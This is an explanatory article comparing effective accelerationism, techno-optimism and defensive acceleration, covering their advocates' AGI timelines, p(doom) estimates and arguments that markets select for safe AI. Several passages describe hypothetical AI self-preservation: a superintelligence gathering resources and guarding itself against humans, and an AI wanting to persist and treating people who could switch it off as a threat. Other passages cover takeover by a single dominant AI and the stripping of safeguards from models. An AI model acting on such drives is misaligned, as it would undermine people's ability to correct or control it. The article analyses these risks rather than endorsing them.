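# Effective accelerationism, techno-optimism and defensive acceleration: why some who expect powerful AI soon see little risk of catastrophe

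## What the three positions claim

Effective accelerationism, techno-optimism and defensive acceleration are positions on how people should develop technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Each took shape in essays and online posts in 2022 and 2023, while a growing number of AI researchers warned that AI might lead to catastrophe. The leading advocates of all three expect AI to become very powerful, but they think that catastrophe is unlikely or that the right technology, built in time, can prevent it.

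Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, involuntary loss of human control over the future, except where a writer defines it differently.

### Origins and aims

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose members want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible, with markets deciding its course. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and treats reducing the danger from AI as a leading cause. In December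 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs computer hardware for AI. Later that month, Verdon said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that he had written the movement's manifesto with a second anonymous account, bayeslord.

The term "accelerationism" is older than e/acc and is most closely associated with the English philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land wrote that capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. The e/acc founders took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they credited him in a footnote to their newsletter *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In their account, companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do,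 and resources flow to those that are useful to civilization as a whole. They argue that regulators who try to direct this process will fail because they have only a crude model of a chaotic system. They therefore recommend finding uses for new technologies through the free market. They also argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours growth.

For AI this means no pause, little regulation and wide access to the models. When Fridman asked Verdon whether there was any middle ground between a halt and full speed, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution", because companies and consumers do not put money into things that harm them. The founders reject fear as the main guide to policy, but they do not oppose safety research as such. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord has called alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human welfare, a valuable kind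 of "reliability engineering".

Some e/acc writers measure success very differently. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists" who expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to spread to the stars. A future in which machines gradually replace humanity could therefore count as progress by the newsletter's standard and as catastrophe by the definition above. Verdon was more reassuring in the interview, where he said he thought the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI, alongside AI with no tie to biology. This forecast is compatible with the *Notes*, but the two have different implications for someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

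Techno-optimism here means the view that technology and markets solve more problems than they cause, and that nobody should slow them. Its best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. The same month, the firm argued in Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, that the free market should decide AI's future and that AI will not destroy the world. Part of the reasoning, as paraphrased in Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), is that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

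Four months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, extended the argument from AI to technology in general. He borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" to describe markets and invention working together, and listed Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths are a form of murder if an AI could have prevented them but was blocked. His list of enemies includes monopolies, cartels, regulatory capture (the shaping of rules by the firms they are supposed to restrain) and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He also listed "existential risk" as one of the labels for what he called a campaign of demoralization. He wants America and its allies to be technologically and militarily strong.

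Andreessen's economic evidence includes the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. This estimate concerns who gains from successful inventions and has little bearing on how often a new kind of technology might go disastrously wrong. The manifesto's only argument on that point is the general record of progress.

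Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (Fortune, 2023), wrote the best-known reply from within the technology world. In *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology has enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay does great harm. He disagreed about the direction of technology, arguing that firms that maximize profit will not automatically build what people most need. He cited the recovery of the ozone layer, which he credited to governments signing the Montreal Protocol, and the fall in the price of solar panels after decades of deliberate public and private effort. He also argued that AI differs from the printing press and the aeroplane because it is a new type of mind that may overtake human beings.

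Buterin called his alternative d/acc. Defensive acceleration is the proposal to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power; the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruist writing, which is to bring protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. Buterin listed four fields for such work:

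- resilient physical infrastructure, such as supplies and communications that keep working when long supply chains break
- defence against disease, such as air filtering, early detection and fast vaccines
- computer security
- "info-defense", meaning tools that help people judge claims when they cannot easily agree on who the attacker is, such as the crowd-written Community Notes on Twitter

He conceded that none of this yet deals with superintelligence. He distrusts plans to give one international body control of the most advanced AI, and thinks the public does too. In each of nine online polls he ran, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly with a ten-year head start. He acknowledged that the samples were small, and they are weak evidence of public opinion. He would prefer to build tools that keep a person involved in each decision, then brain-computer interfaces,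 and eventually some merging of human and machine minds. He also asked whether banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring the models that remain legal to be open source might be more popular than licensing.

Buterin can describe d/acc to an accelerationist as a more selective subspecies of e/acc, while also saying that he would accept government intervention if cultural pressure failed. The physicist Michael Nielsen admired the essay but observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin never specifies what changes to markets would send investment in the right direction. When Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was still whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

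### Three pictures of the road

Buterin opened his essay with three drawings of a figure on a road. In the first, which he captioned as the anti-technology view, safety lies behind and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist drawing, dangers lie behind and utopia ahead, so the only decision is how fast to run. His own drawing also has dangers behind, which gives a reason to keep moving, but the road ahead forks into several paths, some good and some bad, so whether speed helps or hurts depends on the path chosen.

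Verdon and Andreessen both fit the accelerationist drawing, though Andreessen fits it less neatly because he wrote that he is no utopian and expects people to make things better as they go. The anti-technology drawing fits none of the three positions, and it fits many of their opponents badly too. The New Atlantis notes that senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 that warned of extinction from AI. These people build the technology, and a fairer drawing of their view would look much like Buterin's, with one path marked as far more dangerous than the rest.

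### The steps in an estimate of risk

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is easier to examine as the product of three probabilities: that AI becomes powerful, that a powerful AI acts against human interests, and that nothing stops an AI that does. If these were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of catastrophe would be 18%. Someone who lowers the second to 0.05 gets about 2% while still expecting powerful AI. None of the three positions bases its optimism on AI staying weak. The selection premise is supposed to lower the second probability, and the balance and defence premises are supposed to lower the third. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks people who predict doom for this kind of breakdown, with a probability for every step along the way, and that he usually finds a very improbable one.

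The selection premise is the claim that market competition and evolution will favour AI systems whose effects are good. Verdon compares this to the domestication of dogs. People kept the wolves that suited them, and customers likewise pay to run the AI models they find useful and stop running the others. Andreessen applies the idea more broadly, to inventions and ideas, where he says the techno-capital machine "makes natural selection work for us". His toaster argument is separate. If AI is only a tool with no aims of its own, it does not need market discipline to keep it from turning on anyone, though its owners may still use it badly. Buterin rejects both arguments. He points out that a very wide range of goals would give a superintelligence reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans could be in the way. He expects competition to make this worse, since societies that let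 machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control.

The balance premise is the claim that many AI systems of similar strength will keep any one of them from taking over. Verdon relies on it when he says that the world avoids tyranny through rivalry among AI companies, including makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Andreessen makes a similar claim about firms, that markets prevent monopolies, but a market with many firms could still contain one AI system far stronger than the rest. Buterin wants power widely spread, but in *My techno-optimism* he calls a balance among superintelligent AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He adds that even a stable balance might leave humans in the position of pets.

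This premise also bears on the danger of concentrated power, which the strict definition of catastrophe partly leaves out. Verdon counts the concentration of AI in very few hands, especially a mix of government and large companies, among the biggest existential risks. Buterin likewise fears a regime that lasts forever because its surveillance is so complete. Some humans would still be in control in such a world, so it need not be a loss of human control, but that would make little difference to everyone else. The two men are closer on this point than their labels suggest.

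The defence premise is that people can steer technology so that protecting is easier than attacking. It assumes that such a world is technically possible and that somebody can bring it about on purpose, and either assumption could be false even if the other is true. The e/acc founders mostly reject the second because they think control from above is hopeless. Andreessen holds a looser version of the premise that requires no steering. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created, as vaccines dealt with pandemics. Buterin agrees that later versions of a technology often repair the harm done by earlier ones, but says this happens only when people deliberately make it happen.

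### Arrival date, takeoff speed and lead

Arguments about risk often conflate the claim that AI is coming soon with the claim that it will improve fast. The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI appears. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The lead is how far the strongest developer or system is ahead of the next, measured in months or as a ratio of capability.

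A head start matters more when capability grows faster. If two developers follow the same path of growth, with capability doubling every D months, and one is L months ahead, the leader is 2 to the power L/D times as capable as its rival. With a lead of six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The year in which this happens doesn't affect the ratio. This is a simplification, because real capability does not sit on a single scale, and a leader whose AI improves itself might also grow faster than its rival, which would lengthen its lead. Buterin has that case in mind when he warns that the strongest AI could pull ahead very quickly, after which no force could restore the balance. The balance premise may therefore be more likely to hold if powerful AI arrives early and improves slowly than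 if it arrives late and improves suddenly.

### Which position relies on which premise

| Position | Selection premise | Balance premise | Defence premise | Other grounds for optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Relies on it | Relies on it | Rejects steering from above | Humans augment themselves with AI |
| Techno-optimism | Relies on it, mainly for ideas and products | Relies on a version about firms: markets prevent monopolies | Looser version: new technology solves the problems of old, without steering | AI is a tool that people own and control |
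| Defensive acceleration | Rejects it | Rejects it as a stable outcome for superintelligence, but wants power spread widely | Relies on it, though not as a full answer to superintelligence | Humans stay involved in AI's decisions and later merge with it |

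## What the proponents have said about dates and danger

The claim that powerful AI will come soon and will probably not end in catastrophe combines two estimates, a date and a probability. Andreessen thinks powerful AI has already arrived. Verdon gave neither a year nor a probability in his long interview of July 2026. Buterin has given a probability several times and has explained why he changed it on one occasion.

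People usually call the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom), a term that spread beyond AI researchers and online forums in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The proponents' dates are mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and it could exist for years before it changed the economy enough to count as transformative AI. This possible delay explains some of Andreessen's remarks that otherwise look contradictory.

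### Andreessen

In late June 2026, Andreessen discussed AI with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In their conversation, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argued that the largest effects of AI are still ahead, and that many of the biggest obstacles are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. Despite the title, his firm's summary of the conversation gives no probability of doom. A few days earlier, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he had traced many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

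His clearest statement about a date comes from *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan that a16z posted on 20 May 2026. According to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, Andreessen said that the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, were "as smart as a person" and that AI had crossed the line to AGI about three months before, which would be early 2026. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* notes that he cited neither a scientific definition nor any industry consensus. In the same interview, he expected the long-term impact of AI to be overwhelmingly positive.

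He had already posted "AGI is already here" on X on 6 April. Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here* compared the post with his enthusiasm in 2013 for Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, which Google discontinued in 2015. One bad forecast about a gadget is weak evidence about AI. Perhaps more relevantly, Andreessen had money at stake both times, since a16z helped start a fund for companies building Glass apps and now invests heavily in AI.

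In a podcast published three days before that post, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen argued that AI utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world contains eight billion people and their affairs are messy. The two statements are consistent if one is about what the models can do and the other is about how quickly people and institutions will change. On that reading, Andreessen dates AGI to 2026 and expects the economy to take longer to transform, though he doesn't say how much longer.

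Slow adoption is also a reason for calm, since it would give people time to notice problems and correct them. It protects best against dangers that grow with use, such as the loss of many jobs at once. It protects less against a system that acts against its own developer, since the system could do so before hospitals and law firms adopt it.

As for the danger itself, *P(doom)*, an online reference article that collects published estimates, lists Andreessen at 0% and cites a New Yorker article of March 2024. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability after some new evidence E as

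P(doom | E) = P(E | doom) × P(doom) / P(E)

and if P(doom) starts at zero it stays there, whatever the evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1% and then sees something a hundred times likelier in a world heading for doom than in one that is not should move to about 9%. Andreessen presumably means that the chance is too small to bother with, which would agree with his older argument that AI has no drives of its own. He has not published a calculation, though, so nobody can tell how much evidence it would take to change his mind.

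By his account AGI is here and people are still in charge, but the months since early 2026 may not support his estimate of 0%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. If that is right, someone who put the risk at 50% would also have expected these months to pass without catastrophe.

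### Verdon

Verdon explained his current view in July 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. They recorded the episode in Berkeley, at a conference where Verdon had come to argue with the many guests who were worried about AI.

His main reply to predictions of doom was that they help to bring doom about. He called this "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true because people act on it. He said that people who dwell on terrible viruses start exploring designs close to the terrible ones, and then something leaks from a laboratory. In his telling, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, similarly brought on its own trouble with the US government by training a model for offensive computer security. He said AI doom would become much less likely if people stopped thinking about it.

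This argument has some merit, since research into a danger can create the danger. But it concerns what would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe and doesn't establish how high that probability is now. It also covers only disasters that worried people might cause. A model could develop unwanted aims because of how its developer trained it, even in a company where nobody had considered the possibility, and people who had considered it would be more likely to notice.

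Verdon describes a route to conflict between people and machines. He said present systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes like the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, do a bit of work and shut down. If that changed, they might want to persist, and a human subculture bent on unplugging them could then provoke a war. He treats human hostility as the trigger. Someone more worried could accept this account but add that an AI with a strong wish to persist might see people as a threat even if they merely kept the ability to switch it off.

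He is most afraid of a very large gap in capability. He said a company or country far ahead of the rest could model the others well enough to control them, and he fears a "singleton", a single AI without rivals. He accused Anthropic of being obsessed with building one and said it seemed to be "on the edge" of doing so, which is the nearest he came to giving a date. He also described a future in which a world government runs the top laboratories and uses one AI to manufacture public consent, and said he would rather die than let it happen. So he does see serious danger in AI, and his optimism mostly concerns the risk of machines turning on people of their own accord.

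He expects AI to advance gradually. He compared AGI to the horizon of a black hole, which looks like a sharp boundary from far away but feels smooth to someone falling through it. He thinks reaching human level would be only a beginning, because AI has yet to master the physical world, or robots would work properly, and would then still have to master biology and the control of matter at the quantum scale. He also thinks people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power today's chips, so progress may level off for a while before new kinds of computer start the next cycle. His company designs one of those new kinds, and he admitted that this biases him. He said that people who expected a human-level system to improve itself overnight had not understood the thermodynamic limits on computation.

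Hsu put a fair version of the opposing case to Verdon: worried people would welcome as much variety and experiment as possible if they could remove the small chance of things going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because disruptive inventions also come from the unpredictable events at the edges of the distribution. Elsewhere he compared cautious people to savers whose money is safe but does not grow because they stay out of the stock market.

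The comparison overlooks that an investor who loses one stake can usually earn another, while an extinct civilization cannot recover. A civilization that took 70 gambles, each with a 1% chance of ending it, would have about a 49% chance of surviving them all. Verdon's attitude is therefore reasonable only if the chance of ruin in each gamble is very small, and he does not estimate that chance. He did say that standing still also risks ruin, giving the example of an asteroid that a stagnant civilization could not deflect. But asteroids of that size are so rare that a delay of a few decades would barely add to the risk.

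One of the film-makers recording the interview asked Verdon whether he would want China to continue or pause too if the United States paused its most advanced AI work. He replied that even if the two countries made a deal, they would secretly break it because AI has too much upside. He never said which he would prefer. He also rejected the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that such weapons only destroy while intelligence creates order. AI's usefulness does make a pause harder to keep, but it has little bearing on whether AI is safe.

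He said that he used to favour pure decentralization but now sees a case for some balance, with a few simple rules from the top, and that there might be room for some regulation of AI. For now, he thinks no regulation is best, until people work out how the technology "truly works".

### Buterin

Buterin's newest statements are about who should control advanced AI. In a new essay he answered the writer Scott Alexander, who had discussed a "Plan C" in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported on 1 December 2026 that he thinks such a race would breed mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, published on 5 December, lists what he wants alongside Plan C or instead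 of it: open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

In July 2026 Buterin said that the two camps in the argument over AI start from very different assumptions about how fast and how far the technology will advance, according to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026). In his debate with Verdon in March 2026, he said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, Coinlive reported. He named two dangers: powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, and permanent authoritarian control, which Coinlive says keeps him awake at night.

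The latest figure that *P(doom)* lists for Buterin is 12%, from an August 2025 debate on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reported his warning that month that humanity is not good enough at aligning its values to ensure that a superintelligent AI benefits everyone. His only statement about when superintelligence might arrive is in a January 2025 essay, where he wrote about a world in which it could come in as little as five years. That makes 2030 an early possibility, but not necessarily his best guess. In the same essay, which Bitcoinist quotes, he wrote that it is "not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive".

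Buterin explained his estimate of the risk most fully in 2024, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with roots in effective altruism. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reminded him that in 2023 he had put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at around 10%, and asked whether he still did. Buterin said his estimate had fallen to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%".

His reason was that AI had advanced more slowly than many people expected. Progress from March 2022 to March 2023 had felt to him like a profound change, but the next year's progress felt more incremental. Scenarios in which everything goes wrong within five years therefore seemed less likely to him than they had a year before.

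Buterin offered two possible causes of the slowdown. The first was that developers had learned they could spend a billion dollars on training instead of a hundred, a leap that can happen only once. Wiblin doubted that money was running out yet, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $100 million, far less than a large company could pay. The second was that engineers had begun to take the risks seriously and were holding back a little, though Buterin was not convinced of this. He also thought it was good that the public had heard of the risks, even if the subject had become polarized.

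Buterin lowered his estimate because progress looked slow one year, so a run of faster years should raise it again. His later figure of 12% is in fact higher, but little can be concluded from the increase, because *P(doom)* gives no reason for it and someone who says "maybe 9%, maybe 8%" is not claiming to tell 8% from 12% with any confidence. His estimate has stayed near one in ten since 2023, and he has said openly that the speed of progress affects it.

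Buterin also told Wiblin that future historians would probably date the start of roughly human-level AI to 2022 or 2023. Andreessen's date for AGI is about three years later. Buterin is the more worried of the two, yet he gives the earlier date, though they may mean different things by "human level". Their disagreement therefore doesn't come from one expecting human-level AI and the other doubting it.

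Wiblin, whose own estimate was also about 10%, called this almost the most inconvenient probability to have. At one in a thousand, he said, the benefits of faster AI would far outweigh the risk, and at one in two the present course would be plainly crazy. Between 1% and 10%, it is hard to say whether reducing the risk is worth the benefits lost. Buterin agreed and compared the problem to COVID, which was dangerous enough to demand a response but mild enough for people to argue about which one. Someone in that position might understandably look for technologies that lower the risk without giving up the benefits, which is roughly what d/acc proposes.

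### How much the numbers can bear

People who state a p(doom) are often answering different questions. Some mean the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, while others mean the chance that it will if somebody builds AGI. The time limit and the meaning of "doom" also vary. For example, *P(doom)* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 50%, but explains in a note that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that such AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives a chance of more than 25%, so the 50% figure is correct only if it assumes that human-level AI already exists.

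In the same list, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance above 50% on his own impression, and at 10–20% once he takes other people's views into account. He told CNN, as Axios reports, that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The list also has an entry of minus 50%, which cannot be a probability and presumably means that AI will save us from other disasters.

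Verdon told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will slowly lose out while altered humans and purely artificial beings spread, and that he was at peace with all these paths. Someone with that attitude can give a low p(doom) while expecting the same future as someone who gives a high one, because the two define doom differently.

Advocates also choose their words for effect. Verdon told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" and that he had deliberately taken the position opposite to the prevailing one to pull public opinion, and then policy, away from regulation. He added that few people read long, careful posts. His posts are therefore poor evidence of what he believes. The interviews are better evidence, though he was trying to persuade people in them too. Andreessen's manifesto needs the same caution, because he wrote it to rally people who build things.

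The lack of a number is even harder to interpret. *P(doom)* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at "more than 0%", which could mean one in a million or nine in ten. Verdon is not in the list, but his absence should not be read as an estimate of zero. He may think the chance is tiny, or he may avoid naming any figure because his theory of hyperstition implies that doing so would strengthen a belief he wants to weaken.

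### Who expects AI soon and sees little risk

Andreessen fits the description best. He says that AGI is here, and the only probability of catastrophe anyone has attributed to him is zero. But he expects society to change more slowly than AI models do, so he may not expect transformative AI, in the sense of a second industrial revolution, very soon.

Verdon partly fits this description. He talks as if very powerful AI were close, and he thinks an AI is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. But he has not committed to a year, he expects AI to improve smoothly, and he regards a single dominant AI controlled by a company or government as a grave and possibly near danger.

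Buterin also expects AI to advance quickly, but he rejects the idea that the risk is small. In a 2023 survey cited by *P(doom)*, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI would lead within a hundred years to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Buterin's estimate of 12% is more than twice that median. It also falls within the ranges Axios gives for Hinton (10–20%) and for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10–25%), neither of whom is known for thinking AI safe. Buterin belongs with the effective accelerationists and techno-optimists because he thinks people can avoid the catastrophe by building the right things first, though his optimism depends on their doing so.

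## The theory that markets and evolution select for good outcomes

Effective accelerationists believe that markets and evolution already steer AI towards good results, so nobody has to. If they are right, powerful AI systems that act against people should be rare, because selection would favour systems that are useful to people. Their argument starts with the physics of heat.

### From heat to capitalism

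In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders reason as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The founders call this "dissipative adaptation" and credit the physicist Jeremy England. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted in this way.
2. Things that copy themselves use up energy faster, so life and evolution follow as a special case.
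3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because an intelligent organism can spot patterns that lead it to resources.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" in the same contest for resources, and capitalism is the form of intelligence that allocates those resources.
5. Adaptation needs variety. Central controllers suppress variety to make society easier to manage, so in the long run a controlled society falls behind one that is free to experiment.

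They infer that people should speed up the process, which they describe as following the "will of the universe". The claims about markets do not depend on the physics, and many people believe them without having thought about entropy. But if the physics were right, growth would be a law of nature, which would be easier to trust than any particular market.

### What England's result bounds

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England 2012, an early version of a paper published in 2013) derives the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. When a bacterium divides, its atoms obey laws that work equally well backwards. In principle, one of the two cells could fall apart into the nutrients it came from, but this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. The less likely the reverse of a process is, the more entropy the process must produce. When a replicator copies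 itself quickly and breaks down slowly, the copying is very unlikely to reverse, so it must produce a lot of entropy.

In the general form that *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) discusses, the bound is

Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the heat the replicator releases in making one copy, T is the temperature of its surroundings in units of energy, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. The replicator copies itself at rate g and decays at rate δ.

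England applied the idea to the bacterium *E. coli*, using a division time of 20 minutes and an estimate that a bond in one of its proteins lasts about 600 years before breaking by itself. He found that a dividing bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. He also calculated that a certain self-copying RNA molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that drives it supplies about 10. A DNA version copying itself at the same speed would have to release 16 because DNA lasts far longer, and that reaction can't supply that much.

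None of this shows that faster energy use is more probable. Rearranging the inequality gives δ × exp(Q/T + ΔS) as the highest growth rate that physics allows. This limit rises exponentially with heat, which may be part of what the founders have in mind. But it is only an upper limit, and an organism can release much more heat without reproducing any faster, as happens during a fever. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) makes the related objection that living things give off metabolic heat even when they are not reproducing. It also argues that death is not the reverse of birth, so observed death rates cannot be used to estimate the bound for a real organism.

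The bacterium is also an awkward example for the founders because it wastes so little heat. England was impressed by this, and said that a cell producing half as much would be close to the limit of what is possible. Evolution seems to have favored turning food into more bacteria rather than producing heat as fast as possible.

England later developed dissipative adaptation, a broader hypothesis about matter continually driven by an outside source of energy. Even if the hypothesis holds widely, it concerns which arrangements of matter are likely, and a likely arrangement can still be bad. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor's physics might be correct. As England points out, an observer has to decide what counts as a copy, so his inequality applies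 to tumours as well as to civilizations.

### Companies as organisms

Natural selection describes companies less closely than it describes organisms. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, because they grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. Companies don't have one either. They merge, split and copy one another's methods, and when one fails, its employees take their knowledge elsewhere.

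Biologists who study how single cells became animals look for the appearance of a clearly defined new unit for selection to act on. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how life stores information from those that also produce such a unit. Whether human groups have become one is an open question, and *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* treats attempts to describe the higher-level organism as speculative. The founders could drop the claim about an organism and say only that good products and methods spread, which is more plausible and is enough for their argument about AI.

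Another problem is that companies earn money by being useful to people who can pay them. A factory that dumps waste in a river may be very useful to its customers and harmful to everyone downstream. Calling capitalism intelligent doesn't solve this, because an intelligent system can be extremely good at finding what is profitable while ignoring everything else.

The founders' warning about central control is better supported. Regulators work with simple models and incomplete information, and errors at the top spread downwards. Boudry, who is not an accelerationist, gives examples in *What Does AI Want?* He blames excessive caution for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided. He also notes that Denmark and several other countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots than the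 vaccine. These cases show that caution can cause deaths, but they are less informative about a technology whose worst accident might be permanent. Boudry accepts that such risks deserve separate treatment.

### Fisher, Price and a worked example

To support the claim about variety, the founders cite a theorem by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher. Fitness here means the average number of copies that each member of a population leaves in the next round. For types that copy themselves perfectly, Fisher's theorem gives

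change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

With no variance there is nothing to select, so adaptation stops. The founders conclude that society should protect variety.

The Price equation is more general because it follows any trait at all. If z is the trait and w is fitness, then

change in mean z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / mean w

The first term represents selection, in which a trait spreads if those who have it leave more copies. The second term measures how much the trait changes in copying, with Δz as the difference between a parent and its copies. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the equation does not refer to genes, so it can apply to software.

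Suppose two types of AI are equally common, with fitness 1.0 and 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. Selection raises mean fitness by 0.01/1.1, to about 1.109, as Fisher's theorem predicts.

Suppose only the less fit type is safe. In the next round it makes up 0.5 out of every 1.1 copies, so the safe share falls from 50% to about 45%. The Price equation gives the same result, since the covariance between fitness and safety is −0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives a fall of about 4.5 percentage points. If nothing else changes, the safe share is about 14% after ten rounds and below 3% after twenty. If the safe type were the fitter one, its share would rise to 86% after ten rounds. Mean fitness rises by the same amount in both cases, so a rise in fitness is not evidence that AI is becoming safer.

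The example also supports the founders' view that control can reduce variance and fitness. If a regulator banned the unsafe type at the outset, variance would fall to zero and mean fitness would drop from 1.1 to 1.0. But fitness measures only how many copies are made, and the people living alongside these systems might gladly accept that loss.

Buyers and courts can change the result without a ban if they make unsafe systems spread less. In this example, they must cut the unsafe type's fitness by more than a sixth, from 1.2 to below 1.0. If they detect one unsafe system in four and withdraw it before it leaves any copies, the unsafe type's average fitness falls to 0.9 and the safe type starts to win. If they detect only one in ten, it falls to 1.08 and the unsafe type keeps spreading. The result therefore depends largely on whether people can tell the two types apart.

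Copying can also undo the effect of selection. Suppose the safe type is fitter, so that selection alone would raise its share from 50% to about 55% in one round, but users strip the safeguards from a tenth of its new copies. Its share then falls to about 49%. This matters for open-weight models, which users can alter after release.

### The case that markets reward safety

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so the selection premise holds only if buyers, courts or reputation make safety profitable. Boudry and Friederich make the best case that they do, comparing AI to domestic animals. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they usually kill a dog that attacks people or keep it from breeding. This selection is as real as any in the wild, yet it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Verdon's comparison with the taming of wolves relies on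 the same idea. Developers likewise decide which AI models to train, release and retire, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and leaving offspring.

Other dangerous technologies became safer while companies competed to sell them. Airlines investigate every accident and advertise their safety records, because a crash can ruin them. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting the accidents, although critics predicted that competition would wear away safety standards. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that something similar is happening in AI, where pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build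 better alignment tools, since a company will struggle to sell a model that ignores instructions.

This is a serious argument, and it probably explains why companies try so hard to make ordinary AI products helpful. But aviation and nuclear power became safer under strict national and international rules, and Boudry and Friederich list regulation and liability among the pressures that made them safer. Their examples support markets with rules more than they support Verdon's view that AI should have no regulation for now.

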